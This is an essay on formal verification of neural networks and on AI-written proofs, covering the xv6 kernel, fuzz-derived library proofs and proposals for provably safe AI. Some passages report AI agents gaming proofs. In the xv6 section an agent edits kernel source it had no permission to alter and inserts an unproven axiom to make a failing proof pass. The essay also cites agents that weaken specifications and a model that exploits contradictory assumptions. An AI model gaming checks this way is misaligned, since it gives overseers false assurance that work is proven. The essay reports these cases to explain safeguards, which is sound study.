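Verification tools can prove stronger properties of small networks that control machines, because these networks' inputs are physical quantities such as speed and distance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest between these tools. In one set of problems, the tools had to determine whether a controller satisfies its safety conditions in every state within a given range, not just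 near some test examples. The winning tool proved six of the 12 properties and found counterexamples to the other six. The networks had only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters (the values learned in training).

### Exact search

Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which calculate a weighted sum of their inputs and replace a negative result with zero, so each neuron is either "on" or "off". If we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, which standard methods can handle easily. But 300 neurons have 2^300 possible combinations, or about 10^90.

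*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that can skip most of these combinations. The solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent and fixes the inconsistencies as it goes. It considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only when it has to.

Reluplex could analyse networks ten times larger than earlier methods. It was tested on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions and uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Some ACAS Xu problems originally took days to solve, and runs on others never finished. Better algorithms and faster hardware allowed three tools to solve all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

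The problem is nevertheless NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every network would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. It is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can calculate many such conditions and add up the results. Its inputs might also be fractions, but for x between 0 and 1, x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1, so the network can also check that no input is a fraction. Some input then meets every condition exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

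The competition includes 100 networks built in this way, and four of the 13 tools solved all of them. This does not contradict the theory, which concerns how fast the worst-case solving time grows with the size of the puzzle, because these puzzles had at most 100 variables.

### Bounds instead of exact values

Bound propagation calculates a range for each neuron instead of searching through combinations. Take a network with two neurons and one input x, which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1:

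```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, -x)
lead = 1.5 - h1 - h2
```

Here "lead" is the correct label's score minus the other label's, so the network is right whenever lead is positive. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, bounds h1 and h2 separately, each between 0 and 1. This gives a lower bound on lead of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the proof fails. The network is in fact robust, but the method misses this because separate intervals allow h1 and h2 to equal 1 together, when h1 can equal 1 only if x = 1 and h2 only if x = −1.

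Linear bounds preserve the dependence of h1 and h2 on x. Over this range, h1 is at most (1 + x)/2 and h2 is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x, so h1 + h2 is at most 1 and lead is at least 0.5, which proves that the network is robust.

In larger networks, linear bounds also lose precision from layer to layer. The verifier can then use branch and bound, which means choosing a neuron and calculating new bounds separately for its on and off cases. If h1 is on in the example, x is at least 0, h2 is 0 and lead is 1.5 − x. Even simple intervals now give a lower bound of 0.5, and the other case works the same way. The verifier keeps splitting the cases it cannot prove until it has a complete proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

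The winner of the 2026 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines these ideas. It adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to make the bounds as tight as possible, and uses the facts from each split to tighten them further. Graphics processors speed up both steps.

These verifiers are unverified programs, and most calculate with rounded numbers, so their correctness has to be assumed. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for alpha-beta-CROWN and 94 for the tool in fourth place. The competition's organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program could check.

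### Statistical guarantees and insensitive networks

Randomized smoothing does not need to look inside the network. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote much. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least p, where p is more than a half. The answer then stays the same for any change to the image whose length is less than

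R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the method estimates it from samples. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes tests with σ = 0.25, 100,000 samples and an error level of 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 samples agreed, p could only be shown to be at least about 0.99993, which gives R = 0.95. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε makes a change of length 55.4ε, so the guarantee would cover ε only up to about 4.4/255, short of 8/255. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the images harder to recognise.

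Another approach is to build a network whose output cannot change much when its input changes slightly. If the correct label leads by 0.6, and a change of length 1 can reduce that lead by at most 1.5, then no change shorter than 0.4 can alter the answer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the general theorem. Once the limit on the network's sensitivity is known, certifying an answer takes only one run of the network, but the limit also restricts what the network can learn. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network of this kind with 81.6% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracy of 70.6% for changes of length 36/255 but only 42.5% for 108/255.

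### Why certified training costs accuracy

Ordinary networks are easy to fool with small changes to their input, so there is often no robustness to prove. Developers can make them harder to fool through adversarial training, which is training on images that an attack program has altered. But De Palma explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) that verifiers usually cannot prove these networks robust in a reasonable time.

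Certified training makes proof easier by using the bounds during training. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce its "loss", a measure of how wrong its answers are. Certified training calculates the loss from the worst scores that the bounds allow, so the network learns to be both accurate and easy to bound.

Training a network for tight interval bounds conflicts with training it for accuracy. Interval bounds grow with the absolute size of the weights, even where positive and negative weights would cancel in practice. If each of seven layers tripled the width of the interval, a change of 2/255 in the input could become a range of about ±17 in the output. To prevent this, training favours small weights and less sensitive neurons, and the network loses some of its ability to tell similar objects apart.

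One might expect tighter bounds to help, but the loosest kind, simple intervals, works best in training. De Palma attributes this to the fact that they change more smoothly as the weights change. More recent methods mix two kinds of loss. MTL-IBP, for example, uses

loss = α × (loss from the bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack).

The attack may miss the worst image and the bounds may overestimate the loss, so the true worst-case loss lies between the two. Increasing α tends to make the network easier to verify but less accurate on ordinary inputs. De Palma's own method first trains a "teacher" network against attacks, then trains a second network to be provable while matching the teacher's internal features. This improves the trade-off, though it is still worse for the best certified networks than for networks trained only against attacks.

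### CIFAR-10 from 2020 to 2026

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos collected published results and retuned the main methods. The table shows some of these figures, with newer ones from Ladner and colleagues in the last row. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Year | Training method | Ordinary accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
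|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 71.5 | 54.0 | 46.3 | 33.4 |
| 2021 | IBP, improved version | 66.8 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 35.0 |
| 2023 | SABR | 79.2 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 35.1 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 80.1 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 35.4 |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, retuned again | 79.9 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 35.3 |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, competition networks | 83.5 | 66.0 | 57.2 | 35.5 |

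Networks trained without certification passed 95% on CIFAR-10 around 2016, and the best had passed 99% by 2020. The best now have almost no room left to improve, so any gain in a certified network's ordinary accuracy narrows the gap. For networks certified at 2/255, the gap to 99% fell from about 28 points in 2020 to 16 in 2026, and for those certified at 8/255, from about 53 points to 42. Certification does not account for the whole gap, because the best ordinary networks are also much larger and train on many more images.

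Certified accuracy at 8/255 has levelled off, rising by half a point since 2021, which is no more than the variation Kaulen and colleagues saw when they repeated the same training with different random seeds. Every method in the table trains with interval bounds, so the ceiling of about 35% may apply only to this family of methods. At 2/255, certified accuracy is still rising, but more slowly. It gained nine points between 2020 and 2023 and three in the next three years.

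Better tuning explains part of the progress. Kaulen and colleagues retuned CROWN-IBP, the 2020 method, and it reached 76.3% ordinary and 60.9% certified accuracy at 2/255. The improvement in certified accuracy is more than half of the gain in the table. They also found that researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images, which inflates the results. Settings chosen on separate images gave worse results in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255.

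Stronger verifiers would not help much at 8/255. A network's certified accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy under attack, because no proof of robustness can exist for an image on which an attack succeeds. For SABR at 8/255, *Enhancing Certified Robustness* reports 35.7% accuracy under attack and 35.3% certified accuracy, so a perfect verifier could add less than half a point. At 2/255 the figures are 65.8% and 62.6%, a gap of 3.2 points. Better verifiers could gain more on the newest networks at 2/255. For the one in the table's last row, alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of the test images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

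### How this differs from slower software

A certified network runs as fast as an uncertified one with the same structure, because only the values of their weights differ, but its answers are less often right. Faster hardware can make up for a slow verified kernel, but it can't correct wrong answers. Intel could verify a chip without changing it, whereas developers who want a useful proof about a network usually have to change what the network learns, so the lost accuracy is a form of scope loss.

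Whether certification is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often someone attacks the network. Suppose an ordinary network is right on 95% of normal images, and an attack always fools it. The 8/255 network in the table's last row is right on 57.2% of normal images and at least 35.5% of attacked ones, so it gives more correct answers than the ordinary network only if more than half of all images are attacks. The certified network at 2/255 gives more correct answers once attacks exceed about 15% of images.

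Adversarial training is a stronger rival. RobustBench, a public ranking, lists a 2024 network that has about 94% ordinary accuracy and withstands standard attacks at 8/255 on about 74% of test images. This network is much larger than the certified ones. Its robustness is not proven, so a stronger attack might succeed more often, but a buyer who does not need a guarantee would still choose it.

Randomized smoothing also has a large runtime overhead, since a certificate based on 100,000 samples requires 100,000 runs of the network. For the other methods, most of the computing happens before anyone uses the network. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours checking their best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds, the checking took 208 hours and led to the same choice of networks.

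### How large the verified networks are

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, which cover changes to as little as a single pixel or as much as all 150,528 colour values. VGGNet16 has been in the competition since 2022, so the largest network is no larger than it was four years ago, although the tools have improved. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

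Size alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, because changing one pixel leaves most neurons in the same on or off state. The competition's hardest new problems use much smaller networks produced by certified training, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved only 38 of these 60 problems.

Networks designed to limit their sensitivity can be larger. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes image classifiers of this kind with more than a billion parameters. In tests with extra training data, however, larger versions had higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy.

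AI has already reduced the work of building a verifier. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the competition, solving 3,108 problems in the main track to alpha-beta-CROWN's 3,164.

### Guarantees for transformers

Language models are transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound than those of simpler networks because transformers repeatedly multiply together quantities that depend on the input. The competition's two vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers simplified them to make verification feasible, and their ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only about 60%. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties at a perturbation size of 1/255.

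Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. This result warrants caution because the test's designers had removed images they could successfully attack. They acknowledge that such a test may not expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof.

*LipShiFT* (2025) introduced a vision transformer with limited sensitivity to changes in its input. It reached 71.8% ordinary accuracy and 63.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The certificate covers changes up to length 36/255, enough to shift every colour value by about two thirds of one brightness step.

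For text, researchers sometimes verify only a small part of the system. In one competition benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Each property requires the small network to give the same answer throughout a box containing many rewordings of a sentence. The two best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. The proofs do not cover the language model, so a new rewording might fall outside the box.

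*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyzes all of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to check whether tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt could alter the next word the model predicts. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002, but tests showed that some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 40% and the tests found no errors, which is evidence that the certificates hold but not a proof.

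*BEAVER* (2025) gives a sound guarantee about what a language model is likely to write. The verifier checks possible outputs until it has covered every one whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. This suits short outputs better than long ones. If a model gave each word of a 200-word answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer would have a probability below one in a billion. Many harmful answers could each fall below the tolerance and together still be fairly likely. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead bounds the total probability of rare unsafe outputs. Its guarantee is statistical, like that of randomized smoothing.

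Other guarantees for large language models concern the software around them. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) lists filters that provably catch a harmful prompt even if a limited amount of text is added to it, and monitors that enforce explicit rules on a model's actions. Developers can add these to a model of any size without retraining it, so the model keeps its abilities. The guarantee is limited by the quality of the filter or rules, and does not cover the model's own behaviour.

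## Proofs written by AI, 2025–2026

People wrote most of the proofs described in the earlier sections, and their labour was usually the largest cost. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann forecast that AI would soon make such proofs cheap enough for ordinary software.

Kleppmann argued that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost. seL4's proof had taken about half a person-day per line of code, and Kleppmann guessed that only a few hundred people could write proofs like it. AI could already write proofs with an expert's guidance, and he expected it to manage without that guidance within a few years. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* similarly reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to act as its "project manager".

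By October 2026, AI agents had written proofs for a complete Unix-like kernel and for 123 open-source libraries. Experts still designed the kernel proof, but they wrote very little of it.

### Propose, check, retry

An agent here is a language model that can edit files and run programs, including a proof checker. It writes a proof, reads the checker's error messages, changes the proof and runs the checker again.

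Suppose an agent has to verify the binary search function from the first section. It might begin with the loop invariant that x is in the list, at a position at least lo and less than hi. The verifier reports that this can fail before the first pass, because x may not be in the list. The agent then makes the invariant conditional, so that if x is in the list, its position is at least lo and less than hi. This holds at the start and after every pass, so the verifier accepts the proof.

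Language models often make convincing mistakes, but in this loop a mistake usually wastes only computing time because, as Kleppmann notes, the checker rejects any invalid proof.

The loop is safe only if the agent cannot change what it has to prove. Otherwise, it could get the search function accepted by weakening the specification until it allows the function to return false for any input. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) notes that researchers have documented agents gaming proofs, so a success message means little if the agent can alter the specification or the assumptions. The paper's system, CryptoProver, fixes the specifications of a library's public functions. The AI writes only the internal specifications and the proofs, and automatic checks ensure that the fixed parts stay the same.

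### What the xv6 theorem covers

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Unlike the verified seL4, it runs on several processor cores and has a file system, which recovers from crashes.

Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT describe a proof of this kernel in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The main theorem limits what can appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This can hold only if the kernel finds the right program on the disk, gives it memory and handles interrupts correctly, in whatever order the cores act. The theorem also covers power cuts. If the user saves "again" in a file and restarts the machine, reading the file must print "again".

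The proof covers the bytes of the compiled kernel, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. The proof uses the official model of a RISC-V core, along with models that Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote for shared memory, devices and power failures. All these models and the proof checker must still be trusted. To test the models, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated chip, and checked that the models allowed every result they saw.

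The proof handles concurrency through ownership, much as Rust does. A free lock owns the data it protects. Code takes ownership of the data when it acquires the lock and must return ownership when it releases the lock. If two cores each add 1 to a shared counter protected by a lock, the proof for each core can therefore ignore the other core during the read, addition and write. A general theorem about the logic guarantees that these separate proofs together cover every possible order of events.

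The main theorem limits what output may appear but does not require any, so a system that never printed anything would also satisfy it. Running xv6 in an emulator shows that it does print. The theorem also does not rule out one process learning another's secrets, which the later seL4 proofs address.

### How people and agents divided the work

Many Claude Code agents worked in parallel, each with its own copy of the project. Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in the design, and their prompts totaled about three times the length of their long paper.

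The agents were good at finishing proofs but poor at choosing abstractions. For the file system, they first wrote specifications in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, which became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made them describe files, directories and the directory tree instead. The agents also needed help deciding which parts of the kernel should own which data.

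When a task was poorly defined, an agent could spend days adding lemmas without getting any closer to the goal. The researchers threw that work away and started again with a more precise description. Three parts of the proof needed three attempts each. Reviews by other agents also helped. One agent had spent about two days revising its plan for the disk cache without success. After about ten rounds of review with two other agents over a few hours, it finished the proof in about two hours.

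The safeguards mattered when an agent failed to prove that, when the kernel allocates a record for a new file, no other process can change that record between two particular steps. The claim was false because a bug elsewhere in the kernel marked a record as free before the kernel had finished using it. On one attempt, the agent changed the kernel's source code to remove the gap between the steps. On another, it added the missing fact as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. Neither change survived, because the agent had no permission to alter the official source and an automatic report listed every axiom.

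The project found 13 bugs in total. Ten were in the kernel, one was in the text-search program grep, and two were in the official RISC-V model and the tool that translates it into Lean. In one kernel bug, a request to kill process number 0 could mark an unused process record as killed, so a later process that received the record died as soon as it started. Under the faulty RISC-V model, one core could restore a page-table entry that another core had just deleted. The researchers noticed this because they could not complete a proof about page tables, and they thereby corrected part of the project's own trusted base.

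### Cost per line, compared with seL4

The project took 102 days, including building the proof framework. The table compares it with the original seL4 proof. The labour figure for xv6 assumes that both researchers worked on it full time and that nobody else contributed. The costs per line assume pay of about $139,000 per person-year, the rate implied by seL4's published costs.

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
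|---|---|---|
| Lines of kernel code | 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof | about 200,000 | about 1.6 million |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| Labour for specifications, proofs and tools | 20.5 person-years | 0.56 person-years |
| Labour cost per line of code | about $330 | about $12 |

The proof-to-code ratio rose tenfold while labour per line fell by a factor of about 28, so the ratio does not measure effort here. Part of the increase comes from reasoning about machine code, which has 8,725 separate instructions. The proof total also includes proofs about the shell and other programs, whose code is not counted in the 6,657 lines. The researchers also had the agents spell out steps that a person would leave to an automatic search, because Rocq checks the longer version faster.

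The $12 figure excludes AI subscriptions and the servers that kept rechecking 1.6 million lines of proof. Every $3,000 spent on subscriptions would add only 45 cents per line, so subscription spending would have to reach about $77,000 to double the total. The figure also doesn't account for the team's experience, which may be the most important omission. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had worked on verified file systems, including FSCQ and DaisyNFS, for over a decade, and a team without that background would probably have needed longer.

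The xv6 proof built on existing work, such as the official RISC-V model and Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about ownership. But even excluding the work on general tools, seL4's proof took about 16 times as much labour per line as xv6's.

The proofs also guarantee different things, so none of these ratios measures progress exactly. xv6's proof covers multiple cores, a file system and start-up code, while seL4's checks the kernel's behaviour against a fuller specification. But differences in scope seem unlikely to explain a factor of 16, especially since the xv6 proof covers several features that people usually find harder to verify, so AI must account for much of the reduction.

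Maintenance also took less work. Any change to the kernel's source can move instructions and addresses throughout the compiled file, which breaks many proofs at once. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human experts would be willing to repair them after every compilation. The agents repaired them within several hours each time and wrote scripts to make later repairs easier. For seL4, even a small optimisation took people two or three days to verify. But the changes to xv6 were mostly bug fixes, so they do not show how long a major new feature would take. Changing existing specifications remained the slowest part, because each change affected many other files.

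### Speed relative to itself and to Linux

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a kernel not designed with a proof in mind. Apart from fixing bugs, they made only a few minor changes, such as disabling unsafe debugging code for students. The verified kernel should therefore run at about the same speed as the original.

They also kept the compiler's optimisations. At one point the kernel divides a distance in memory by 360, the size of one process record. Division is slow, so GCC replaces it with a shift that divides by 8 and then a multiplication that has the effect of dividing by 45. If the multiplication used 8-bit numbers, which wrap round at 256, multiplying by 165 would undo multiplication by 45, because 45 × 165 = 7,425, which is one more than a multiple of 256. To divide 720 by 360, the program would shift to get 90, then calculate 90 × 165 = 14,850, which wraps round to 2, the correct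 answer. The xv6 proof establishes that the shortcut is correct here, which depends on the distance always being an exact multiple of 360. The seL4 team's tool, by contrast, could not check every function at GCC's normal optimisation level.

Comparing xv6 with itself does not show how it would perform against Linux. xv6 is kept simple so that students can understand it, which makes it slower. For example, its file system was slower than Linux's ext4 in the FSCQ tests. xv6 also waits for the disk to store each block instead of letting the disk collect writes in its cache, and the crash-safety proof relies on this waiting. Linux has many more optimisations and perhaps thousands of times as much code. The xv6 result suggests that agents can verify an existing simple design without slowing it down, but nobody has yet tried this on a full-sized kernel with a fast design.

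### Libraries that people already use

Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, chose a weaker property that they could state for many programs at once. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, tests open-source libraries by feeding them large numbers of generated inputs and looking for crashes. Each test passes its inputs to the library through a short program called an entry point. The team automatically converted these tests into specifications, each stating that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash.

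According to EconoTimes, the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers put in their own code). Keles puts their total length at a billion lines, but Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) and the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) both put it at about 180 million. OpenNET adds that a compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The xv6 proof has about 183 lines per instruction, probably because xv6 runs on several cores and has a much more demanding specification.

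Using existing tests as specifications saved a lot of work, but a library that returns wrong answers without crashing would still pass. For at least one algorithm, Claude proved the stronger property that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the format's published standard. The effort also uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The two results are not entirely independent, because Zeldovich co-wrote Anthropic's report and both projects used Claude.

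The team proved these theorems without slowing the libraries down, but they verified a version that few people run. They compiled the libraries for RISC-V and linked them with musl, a simple version of the standard C library. Most users have x86 or Arm processors and glibc, which is more heavily optimised. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, compares the two C libraries' functions for testing whether two pieces of text are equal. On RISC-V, musl's version has 14 instructions and four branches, while the glibc version that Leip's team had to verify has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and uses wide vector instructions. Anyone running exactly what Anthropic verified would have to give up such optimisations.

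Zellic, a security company, and V12 have begun to fill this gap. They started in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October they had a Lean model of x86 programs running under Linux and a proof about a complete program linked with glibc. The proof covers the program from launch to exit, including memory allocation and input and output. It assumes one particular processor and a single thread, and it does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up. This demonstration uses small examples, but it suggests that the extra complexity of x86 is manageable.

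Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal, described in the first section, also cover code that Signal's developers had already written and tuned. They contain 250 lines of proof for every line of specification or model that people have to trust.

### Making code faster under a fixed theorem

Making proofs easier to write can also reduce runtime overhead, because developers can verify optimisations that they would once have left out. For example, the main theorem of lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib from the first section, states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but it does not specify how the file is compressed. An agent could replace the compressor's method of searching for repeated text, repair the proof, and keep the new version if it ran faster. The theorem would stay the same however many times the code changed, so nobody would have to check each version for lost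 data.

The theorem also allows a program that copies its input unchanged, so an agent judged only on speed could write one, or invent a format that no other program can read. A sensible set-up would measure file size as well as speed, and add a theorem that the output follows the published format, like the one Claude proved about the Linux code.

Wang and colleagues have already used this approach to speed up the programs that CompCert compiles. If an agent could repair the proof of seL4's message code overnight, the kernel's developers would have much less reason to leave their fastest version unverified.

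### Specifications that say too little

Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, think it already has. In one benchmark they cite, AI-written models of real systems scored almost 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code. One task was to describe how Etcd, a database copied across several machines, keeps the copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the textbook algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's Lean translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

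A specification can also be vacuous, with conditions that can never hold. For example, a system that can never receive a request satisfies the rule "every request gets a reply." *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces automatic detection of this problem to a 2001 paper by Beer and colleagues on model checking, a method that searches the possible states of a system. Commercial model checkers now routinely look for such cases.

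AI makes vacuous theorems more likely, because an agent that searches hard for any valid proof may first find a contradiction in the theorem's assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an olympiad problem about infinite words whose Lean translation contained such a contradiction, which a model used to "prove" the theorem without solving the problem. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a faulty Lean statement about the zeros of a function. The statement looked faithful when translated back into ordinary language, but two of its conditions contradicted each other.

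The xv6 project had a similar problem with its theorem about crashes. The theorem assumed that the machine always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, instead of the disk as the crash had left it. A file system that lost all its data in a crash would have satisfied the theorem, even though its conditions were not contradictory. Rocq could not have detected the flaw, because the proof was valid. The agents had recorded the flaw in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. The researchers discovered it near the end, when they asked an agent to archive the documents of completed projects and it replied that crash safety was unfinished. They then had to prove the real theorem.

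### Remedies

Some vacuous theorems are easy to find automatically. The tool in *Beyond LLM Judge* replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless statement and reruns the same proof, which should then fail. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the theorem's conditions contradict each other. This test should expose the false theorem about 3^x = 5 in the first section. The tool also checks whether a trivial proof is enough, which would suggest that the theorem establishes very little.

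*KaPilot* (2026) uses AI to write specifications for Kani, a verifier for Rust. An AI could satisfy Kani by giving a function the precondition "false", since no call could meet that precondition. Kani detects this by checking whether any execution can reach each annotation. Neither tool would have caught the xv6 mistake, because that theorem's conditions could be met.

A larger proof can test many of its own specifications. Suppose an agent gives a function in xv6 a precondition that nothing satisfies. The proof about that function is worthless, but the proof of any function that calls it must first establish the precondition, and will fail. Kaashoek and Zeldovich connected all the parts of the kernel in this way, up to a final theorem that mentions only the machine and its console, so they could check most of the internal specifications less carefully. No other proof uses the final theorem,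 however, so people have to read it and its assumptions themselves, and the crash-safety mistake was at this level.

To model existing code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating it into the proof language with a fixed program instead of letting an AI describe it. If the translator has a bug, correcting it once corrects every model. An easier check is to run the model and the original program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This can find differences but cannot prove there are none.

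People also need to review the specifications, and there are now far more of them. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. When a proof took years, its authors risked their reputations if the theorem turned out to be trivial, and other researchers had time to examine it. Neither safeguard works as well when anyone can produce a proof in a few days.

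Reading a specification is still far less work than writing or reading a proof. If a reviewer reads 100 lines an hour, the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs would take 260 hours, or about six and a half working weeks. At the same speed, the 6.5 million lines of proof would take 65,000 hours.

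## What the record implies for provably safe AI

Some researchers want to control powerful AI with machine-checked proofs. A common objection is that proofs cost too much for any company facing competition. The history of verified kernels, compilers and cryptography is good evidence on whether that is true, but it covers only some of what these researchers want proved.

### The proposals

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. The computer checks the proof before running the program, so users don't have to trust the program's author. The BCF extension to Linux already does something similar for small programs that users load into the kernel.

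Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the idea to machines such as AI chips, drones and DNA synthesisers, which would act only when given a proof that the action complied with agreed rules. A group trying to spread a deadly virus would face a check at every stage, from designing the virus with AI to launching the drones that release it.

Proponents of provably safe AI expect that the AI systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes using powerful networks only to discover knowledge and algorithms, then having AI rewrite these as ordinary programs with proofs. Tegmark gives the example of a scientist who invents a way to fly a rocket to the space station. We would ask for the method as code and verify it, rather than have the scientist steer. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can turn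 a larger share of what they know into code. If so, the approach would work best for the most intelligent networks, which most need control.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a design that can leave the network as it is and check its proposed actions instead. It has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
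- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that an action meets the specification if the world model is right.

The verifier and world model together check each action, which goes ahead only if it passes. The proof may rule out harm completely or put an upper limit on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues think a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable version of the network. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

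### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024, was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. ARIA planned to build tools for writing world models and proofs, train specialised AI to use them, and try the result on physical systems such as power grids. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding for the applications.

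In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the work on specialised AI. David Dalrymple, who led the programme at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

ARIA later also dropped the second phase of physical applications, which was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, and rapid progress proved this wrong. The first-phase projects will still finish. One team has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains.

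The programme now concentrates on its tools and on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million for work ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. Physical systems remain a longer-term aim, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

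### The competitiveness argument

The argument that companies would not adopt provably safe AI has three premises:

1. Companies in a competitive market reject safety measures that make their products much more expensive or less capable.
2. Verified systems have been more expensive or less capable than unverified ones.
3. Provably safe AI would have similar drawbacks.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that companies have an incentive to skip expensive safety measures, and call the extra expense a "safety tax". DEC, for example, cancelled its VAX security kernel when few customers would pay for the extra security. But other companies have paid for proofs. Intel started verifying its arithmetic circuits after the Pentium bug, and Amazon and Apple verify their cryptography. These companies would bear much of the cost of a mistake, and the proofs did not make their products worse.

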